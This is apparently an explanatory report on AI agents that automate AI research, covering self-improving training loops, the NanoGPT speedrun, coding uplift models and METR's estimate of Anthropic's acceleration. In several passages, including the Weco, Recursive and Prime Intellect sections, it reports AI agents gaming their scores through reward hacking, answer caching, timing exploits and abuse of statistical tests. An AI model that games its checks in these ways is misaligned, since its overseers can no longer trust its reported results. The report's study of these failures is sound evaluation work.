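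A score can also become misleading when nobody cheats. Amazon's A-Evolve-Training, the system that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, entered an NVIDIA contest in solving logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents changed the training data or settings, ran the training and tested the results. One of the eight kept the original recipe to show how much scores varied by chance. A separate agent then rewrote the plan for the next round. The loop had a development score that it could compute itself and the contest's public leaderboard as an external check. Shi and colleagues report both:

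| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting recipe, written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3, agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest. They raised its development score on those puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but its leaderboard score hardly moved. When another agent trained the model less on equations, the model's development score on them fell but its leaderboard score did not. Evidently, the equation puzzles were not what limited the leaderboard score.

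The planning agent then told the others to look for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the puzzle types in the training data. The final model scored 0.86, one point below the best human entry, and ranked 8th out of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

Shi and colleagues consider this change of plan a discovery because the system revised what it counted as evidence. The agents worked out which part of the score was misleading and designed tests that confirmed it. But people had already written the rule that the leaderboard outranked the development score, and had told the planning agent to watch the gap between them. Without an external score, the system would probably have kept the 0.93 recipe.

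The practical gain was also small. The leaderboard score rose by one point after the change of plan, in a single campaign that nobody has repeated. Because the loop used the leaderboard after every round to choose what to try next, a fresh set of puzzles would give a better estimate of how good the final model is.

### Rewriting an agent against a hidden score

Weco designed AIDE², its system in which one agent rewrites another, to guard against misleading scores. The agent being rewritten sees a public score while it works on a task. Software then grades its final answer on hidden data, and the system keeps a rewrite only if its average grade on that data beats the best so far.

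In the main run reported in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system proposed 99 rewrites over eight days. It accepted seven and rejected 92, some of which were too buggy to grade. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of the agent that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that relied on that score could have accepted many of them.

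The accepted changes would be familiar to an engineer. The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution and reread its full history at most steps. The final version develops several approaches and regularly tries combining the best solution with a different one. It also reads a short summary of its history instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left money for more attempts. One new rule was meant to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Weco replayed the later tests, it found that the rule had never changed a choice.

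The final grade is the highest of many noisy measurements, so it probably overstates the improvement. Weco therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. It beat the starting agent on all of them. The comparison with the hand-tuned agent is less clear:

- **Programming contests.** The final agent scored 1790 and the hand-tuned agent 1511. This is a large lead, but the hand-tuned agent did no better here than the stripped-down starting agent, which scored 1536.
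- **Weather forecasting.** The final agent improved a forecasting program by 0.79 on Weco's scale, compared with 0.40. The hand-tuned agent's three attempts varied widely.
- **Kaggle competitions.** The final agent's average ranking was slightly higher, at 0.722 compared with 0.708.
- **Research codebases.** The two agents tied, at 19.9% and 19.6%.

Even a tie is impressive, since it means eight days of work matched two years of engineering. The improvements also partly carried over to other models. On the programming contests, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness outscored the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the starting harness, but on the Kaggle competitions, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

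Weco also checked for reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Agents wrote small GPU programs and saw how fast each one ran by itself. Weco then ran the programs inside real training code and counted a case as reward hacking if less than half of the speed-up remained or the program crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the hand-tuned agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent and the hand-tuned one differed by about three cases. The test also can't distinguish an attempt to game the score from a legitimate program that happens to work badly elsewhere. Noqta reports that Weco's July announcement gave figures of 63% and 34%, a somewhat larger fall.

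During the run, AIDE² patched a scoring script that crashed whenever any test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it repaired the script instead of exploiting it. The patch was reasonable, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how its work was scored, and a less benign rewrite might have abused this ability.

### Letting the evaluator improve too

A fixed score also limits how far a loop can go. Once agents pass nearly every test, the tests can no longer show which agent is better. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Alex Iacob explains that a test defines progress as well as measuring it, so a system that improves itself can't progress beyond what the test measures. Iacob and colleagues at Cambridge, the chip company NVIDIA and elsewhere built a system in which the evaluator changes along with the agents. They named it after the Red Queen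 in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

An evaluator that could change at any time might simply become easier to please. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, prevent this by dividing the search into phases:

1. One AI evaluator scores all the agents and stays the same throughout the phase.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs.
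3. At the end of the phase, a rival takes over if it does better on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two different evaluators are not comparable.

The method helped even on programming tasks that already had automatic tests. On the DeepSWE benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to think only briefly, passed 68.8% of unseen tasks in a simple standard harness. A search guided by the tests alone produced a harness that raised this to 75.0%, and adding an evolving AI code reviewer raised it to 82.1%. At high effort, the advantage shrank to 2.7 points, with the evolved harness scoring 85.7% and the simple one 83.0%, so the better harness mostly made up for less thinking.

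The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and four AI reviewers judged them. The reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the Red Queen system's best writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. But the most lenient reviewer accepted 86% of those papers and the strictest only 5%, and one of the four came from the same search that produced the writer. No human reviewed the papers. The experiment shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether its papers were better science.

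Proof writing had a similar problem. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, while a human-built system for mathematical Olympiads averaged 4.07. Without the Red Queen system's own grader on the panel, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the human-built system 4.08. The human-built system also earned full marks on more of its proofs, 55% compared with 48%.

The method did correct one bias. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues began rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and the search found one that accepted both kinds at similar rates. This reward makes sense only if the accepted AI papers were bad. If agents start to write good ones, the same reward will favor reviewers that reject them.

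### The public speedrun

Companies decide which of their own experiments to publish. The NanoGPT speedrun is a more open comparison, a contest in which anyone can try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Every record comes with its code.

METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas sped it up by another factor of 3.0, and new ideas by a factor of 1.6. Much of the progress came from applying known techniques, which agents should be good at.

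Four of the records credit an AI agent, each alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in originality, though one agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. Most of the recent human records were no deeper, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas. The public history also leaves out how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed and how much computing they used. METR (2026) noted in July that reports of AI contributions to problems like this one are biased towards successes.

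METR then ran its own test, giving six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, $10,000 of human work would produce a speed-up of about 4%. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that a 1% speed-up takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail.

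Other systems have done better. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026), from Recursive, a company that automates research, reports record results on three benchmarks, one of them for training small models quickly. Recursive's system, too, tried to game the scores on all three, according to besthub.dev's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. Its attempts included saving answers to reuse later and exploiting the way the software measured time. Recursive responded with stricter automatic checks.

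The largest public test is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, in which the AI company Prime Intellect did 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. After almost nine days, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. Most models closed less than a third.

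This is a strong result for an agent working without help, but the agent mostly rediscovered known ideas. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ideas all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training. The last 18% of the gap may also be the hardest to close. In NanoGPT-Bench, a related test by the company Intology, agents took about 2.7 days to recover less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

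When Prime Intellect compared the models in these runs after equal numbers of experiments, their ranking hardly changed. The models had similar ideas but differed in how they handled the results. Weaker ones dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when the problem was a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and later went back to failed ideas in case other changes had made them useful. Anthropic has suggested that agents might make up for poor research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, by running huge numbers of cheap experiments, but more experiments don't help much if the agent misreads the results.

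In earlier runs, models abused the statistical test for a record, so Prime Intellect locked the scoring script and required eight training runs on fixed random seeds. It then found no cheating in hundreds of hourly checks. Like Weco's hidden grades, these precautions suggest that careful scoring can prevent much reward hacking, at least when people know which tricks to expect.

### What people still decided

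| Experiment | Who chose the problem | Who wrote the score | What agents could change | Compute or cost | Main result | Outside the original measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's supervision study | Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic's researchers | Training methods and code | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | 0.97; two people reached 0.23 | 0.94 on maths, 0.47 on code; no clear gain in production |
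| A-Evolve-Training | Amazon's team, by entering NVIDIA's contest | NVIDIA (leaderboard); Amazon's team (development score) | Training data and settings; search plan | Several weeks on clusters of H200 GPUs | 0.86; the best human entry reached 0.87 | No test on other tasks |
| AIDE² | Weco | Weco, using hidden data | The harness of a research agent | Eight days, with a fixed budget per task | Grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778 | Beat the starting agent on four new benchmarks; level with or ahead of the hand-tuned agent |
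| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Cambridge and its partners | AI evaluators, checked against fixed tests and human labels | The agents' code and their evaluators | Up to 222 million tokens for the paper-writing search | 82.1% on DeepSWE; 75.0% with a fixed evaluator | Smaller gain at high effort; no human readers for the papers |
| Prime Intellect's speedrun | Speedrun organisers and Prime Intellect | Speedrun organisers and Prime Intellect | Parts of the training script | Eight H200 GPUs for up to nine days per run | 81.7% of the gap to the human record | No test on larger models |

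Agents can now run a research project from start to finish if the problem they are given already has a way to score results. In all five cases, people chose the problem and set a standard of success that the agents were not allowed to change. The Red Queen system came closest to an exception, but fixed tests and human labels still determined which evaluators took over.

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. They tried hard to make their own tests resistant to gaming, but the agents still gamed them.

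## How much does faster coding speed up research?

AI companies' best-known statistics are about code, because coding is what their staff use AI for most. Estimating the speed of AI progress from these statistics requires converting the amount of code into researcher uplift (how much more each researcher produces), then converting that uplift into the pace at which models improve.

### Amdahl's law

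Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, such as designing experiments, interpreting results and going to meetings. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the week's work takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, so the researcher gets 1.78 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would get only twice as much done.

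Under Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This overall speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

The share *p* has to describe the researcher's time before AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI and four hours in meetings. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, those eight hours of work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, an overall speedup of 2.5. Someone who spent half the day coding before getting AI would see a speedup of only 1.6, even though both could truthfully say that they spend half their time coding.

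Amdahl's law also assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. But people write more code when coding gets faster. They run extra analyses or build tools they would previously have done without. If the extra code has some value, the gain can exceed Amdahl's limit.

### Eight times as much code

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out this gain from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as many lines of code per day as they did before AI agents. Kwa treats research as the product of two inputs, code and everything else, and combines them with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard tool in economics:

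*Y* = *C*^*β* × *R*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *R* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If *C* grows by a factor *M* and *R* stays the same, the uplift is *U* = *M*^*β*. Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. With *M* = 8, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

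The answer depends heavily on *β*. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift would be 2, and if they spent 70%, it would be 4.3. Kwa is very unsure about *β* but uses one half throughout. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

In a Cobb-Douglas function, more code always helps, however little other work accompanies it. Kwa therefore also uses a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The elasticity, *σ*, measures how readily one input replaces the other when their relative cost changes. If code becomes 1% cheaper in hours compared with other work, the best ratio of code to other work rises by about *σ*%. At *σ* = 0 the two are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless by themselves.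 At high values they are more like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case where *σ* = 1. The uplift is

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where *g* is how many times faster an hour of coding has become. Setting *σ* to 0 turns this formula into Amdahl's law.

Anthropic hasn't published *g*, but it has published *M*. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, the two are related by *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1). Kwa solved the equations for *M* = 8 and various values of *σ*:

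| Elasticity (*σ*) | Speed-up per hour of coding (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (*U*) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects roughly cancel out. When *σ* is low, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, which lowers the uplift. But researchers would also spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become enormously more productive. The large amount of time this would free for other work raises the uplift.

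How well the effects cancel depends on *M*. Near *σ* = 1, raising *σ* by one changes the natural logarithm of *U* by about *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*]. The bracket is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.39. At *M* = 8 it is 0.08, so with *β*(1 − *β*) = 0.25, *U* changes by about 2%. The effects nearly cancel here because *M* happens to be close to 7.39. If code output had grown a hundredfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 10 at *σ* = 1 but only 3.8 at *σ* = 0.5.

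The table also helps narrow down *σ*. Kwa thinks coding has probably become less than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. If so, *σ* is at least 0.5. Amdahl's case, *σ* = 0, is impossible in this model. In that case, researchers who used to spend half their time coding would at most double their code, because any more would be useless to them.

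So far the model treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up a throwaway script more than code that a large training run depends on. In another version, Kwa separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If half of coding time went to low-stakes code before AI, AI must have made that code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.49, and it falls from 2.66 to 2.33 as the low-stakes share rises from 30% to 90%.

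### Is the extra code worth having?

All these versions assume that a line of code today does as much as a line did before AI, but it may do less because models can use more lines than necessary. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers allowed to use AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed change. Dividing by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

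Kwa doubts that wordiness matters much more than this. At the end of 2025, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and code per person was 2.5 times the old level. A quarter later, it was 5.8 times the old level. Newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before them, so most of the growth in that quarter should be real. But the earlier 2.5-fold rise could still come largely from longer code.

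A more serious problem is code that works but barely matters. Kwa lists examples from METR, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If people choose sensibly, such code has some value, but possibly very little. If someone can use AI to write in one hour what would take 25 hours by hand, and chooses this over an hour of important coding by hand, they must think the 25 hours' worth of code is at least as valuable as the one hour's worth of important code. Each of those 25 hours' worth could therefore be as little as a twenty-fifth as valuable.

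Researchers may also choose badly how to use their time. The model infers the value of code from how much time they devote to it, so if they code because it's fun, the model overstates how much the code helps research. This weakens the argument that *σ* is at least 0.5. Kwa reasons that researchers wouldn't waste their time, so code must be a reasonable substitute for other work. Someone confident that code is a poor substitute could just as well conclude from the eightfold increase that researchers are wasting time.

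Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush suggests that if code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions whom the eightfold figure covers. Anthropic averages over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the figure may not describe researchers.

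Evidence from ordinary software suggests that the discount could be large. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, slightly more than Anthropic's eightfold increase. Pull requests, which are proposed changes ready for review, rose by 65%, and software releases by only 20%. For 8.4 times as much code to produce 1.2 times as much output, *β* would have to be about 0.09 instead of 0.5.

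Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort needed at the next. If Kwa's model used that value, Anthropic's coding would have to be about 270 times as fast, and its contributors would spend only about 1.5% of their time coding. That is hard to believe, so at that elasticity much of the new code would have to be worth very little.

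Kwa's case should be stronger for research than for commercial software, because a script that tests one idea can be valuable to a researcher even if it is never released. Releases are also a crude measure, because one can contain far more than another. But Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose while the apps' total use in their first three months did not. Kwa's 2.83 is therefore probably closer to an upper bound on the gain from code than to a best guess.

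### What people report

A simpler approach is to ask researchers how much more they get done with AI. In 2025, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and getting a 50% productivity boost from it. By March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that they got about four times as much done as they would without AI.

The March question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the least useful extra tasks. But Anthropic says many respondents may not have thought carefully about this, and it expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was only about 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

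METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three ways, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. They may be lower than the reported speedup because AI also speeds up work of little value, such as building a dashboard that the project hardly needs.

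Even the lower answers may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about its earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

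### Randomised trials

That earlier research was a trial run from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* reports that the speed-ups forecast beforehand ranged from 24% to 40%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

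The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, which are much better. The gap between belief and measurement is more relevant, because it shows that skilled people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup. It doesn't justify subtracting 40 percentage points from every later survey estimate, though. An error that makes a small loss look like a small gain need not grow in proportion when the gains are large.

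METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include increases in time, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

By then the design had stopped working well, for several reasons:

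- **Missing developers.** More people refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- **Missing tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it. One finished none of those tasks.
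- **Overlapping work.** Developers often did something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to record how long either task took.

The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are likely too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

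The tasks that developers did submit hint at the size of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations were therefore somewhat informative, but even on those tasks the speed-up was far short of a doubling. The tasks that developers held back could be very different.

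### Transcripts of agents at work

METR's transcript study used 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026, so nobody had to work without AI. An AI judge read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided these estimates by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

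The seven people's time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on their true uplift. The study leaves out work done without Claude Code, and the judge's time estimates were usually longer than people's in METR's comparison. Some of the work would not have happened without AI, and in a sample of eight changes from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The method also misses time spent reading an agent's output if the person typed nothing in that window.

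The person with the largest savings kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the other six averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. This suggests that running several agents at once saves time, a gain that METR's first trial could have missed because its developers did one task at a time. But people may give their least important tasks to a second or third agent.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of their days, contributors produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This code is at least for an AI company's own product. But a change merged on one day may contain work from the whole previous week, so those days don't show a typical speed-up.

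### From uplift to faster progress

Suppose that Anthropic's researchers really do produce 2.83 times as much. Their experiments still need chips. Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research on better methods is

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is the researcher uplift and compute is the growth in computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1 because research would go twice as fast if both the staff and the experiments did. With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.83 makes this research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling its pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

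Kwa uses an uplift of 3.5 as the point at which Anthropic's overall pace of progress would double, but by Greenblatt's estimates, doubling takes a larger uplift. An uplift of 3.5 would make research on methods 1.77 times as fast. Only two thirds of progress comes from better methods, so overall progress would be 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.51 times as fast. To double overall progress, research on methods would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

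The same calculation can be applied to the other estimates. The last column shows what happens if the exponent on labour is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible:

| Estimate of uplift | Research on methods | Overall progress | Overall progress, other exponents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research, April 2026) | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1–1.2× |
| 2 (highest median for value in METR's survey) | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.2–1.4× |
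| 2.83 (Kwa, Cobb-Douglas) | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.2–1.7× |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 2.1× | 1.8× | 1.3–2.1× |

Anthropic's own conversion is much more conservative. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it had observed in a survey. If overall progress is a simple power of uplift, that implies an exponent of only about 0.19 on labour. Greenblatt is very sceptical and thinks a fortyfold uplift would much more than double the pace. Anthropic didn't publish the model behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether it expects computing power to be a severe bottleneck or doesn't take the survey's fourfold figure at face value.

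Anthropic gives some evidence of a gap between productivity and progress. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some of the apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

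## Is AI progress speeding up because of AI?

Estimating the pace of AI progress from researcher uplift requires a guess at every step. Researchers can instead measure how fast models are improving, check whether the rate has changed, and then work out how much of the change AI caused. The last step is the hardest, because AI companies have been adding chips, staff and new training methods at the same time.

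### One scale for every model

No benchmark stays useful for long, because old models score close to zero on new tests and new models score close to 100% on old ones. A capability index avoids this problem by estimating a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

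These indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing, where different students often take different exams. It assigns each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right, and a more able model should get more.

Suppose that every 10 points of ability triple a model's odds of answering correctly. A model 10 points above a benchmark then scores 75%, one 20 points above it scores 90%, and one 10 points below it scores 25%. Three models have these results:

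| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old | 75% | Not tested |
| Middle | 90% | 25% |
| New | Not tested | 50% |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 100, the old model's ability is 110 and the middle model's is 120. The middle model scored 25% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 130. The new model gets half of it right, so its ability is also 130. The new model is therefore 20 points better than the old one, although they never took the same test. Real results don't fit together this neatly, so software calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all of them.

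The estimates are least reliable near the top of a benchmark. In this example, a score of 96% puts a model about 30 points above the benchmark, and 99% puts it about 40 above. The rise from 96% to 99% counts for as much as the rise from 50% to 75%, but a few errors in the answer key could hide it.

### From scores to a ratio of slopes

The best models' scores on these indexes tend to rise in a roughly straight line. Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130, and its data on the recent acceleration score Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 154, which gives a slope of about 17 points a year. But the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the slope could be from 15 to 20. Fitting a line through many models reduces this error.

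To look for an acceleration, analysts fit scores over time with a line that bends once, at time *T*. The score is *a* + *b*₁*t* before the bend and *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂(*t* − *T*) after it. The ratio of the slopes, *b*₂/*b*₁, measures the acceleration. If scores rose by 14 points a year before the bend and 28 after it, the ratio is 2.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Analysts therefore need to check that the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI compared the two kinds of line on four measures and favoured the bent line on three. It favoured the straight line on the fourth, WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A real bend also might not show up because the benchmark has only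 about a year of data from before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

The ratio also depends on the scale. Treating a 28-point gain in one year as twice the progress of a 14-point gain assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at every level of ability. A different assumption about how scores rise with ability could stretch the top of the scale and change the ratio, even with the same test results.

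### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR used a ratio of this kind in its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the other data it saw, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of AI's speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

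METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's baseline covers a longer period.

Mowshowitz reports that recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that without them one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Anthropic's earlier figures fit that description. Anthropic had drawn a line through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend, but Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above it.

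Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic has hardly accelerated. When METR used models from all developers, it got 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap between this and Anthropic's ratio. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and make 1.4 closer to the truth. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, the competitors' scores may have distorted the combined estimate, and Anthropic's own trend would be more reliable.

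METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It based this partly on evidence that is not public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one piece of that evidence, a leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, from which METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. Partly because of evidence like this, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

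All these figures concern well-specified tasks, where software or an answer key can score the result. METR is uncertain how closely progress on such tasks tracks broader ability. One reason for doubt is that models did much worse on tasks requiring judgement in METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at programming but much more slowly at choosing what to program.

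### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. The figure is a share of the *change* in pace and is unrelated to the 80% of Anthropic's code that Claude writes.

Only part of the reasoning is public. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one major alternative explanation. It thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the present, not the whole year. This timing makes sense because research affects the index only after a company has used the results to train a model. The scores from late 2025 therefore reflect work from earlier that year, when agents were much weaker.

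Based on the interviews, METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with the 80% figure, since AI could still speed up a lot of work under human direction. But it doesn't show where the figure comes from, and Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current acceleration mainly to AI.

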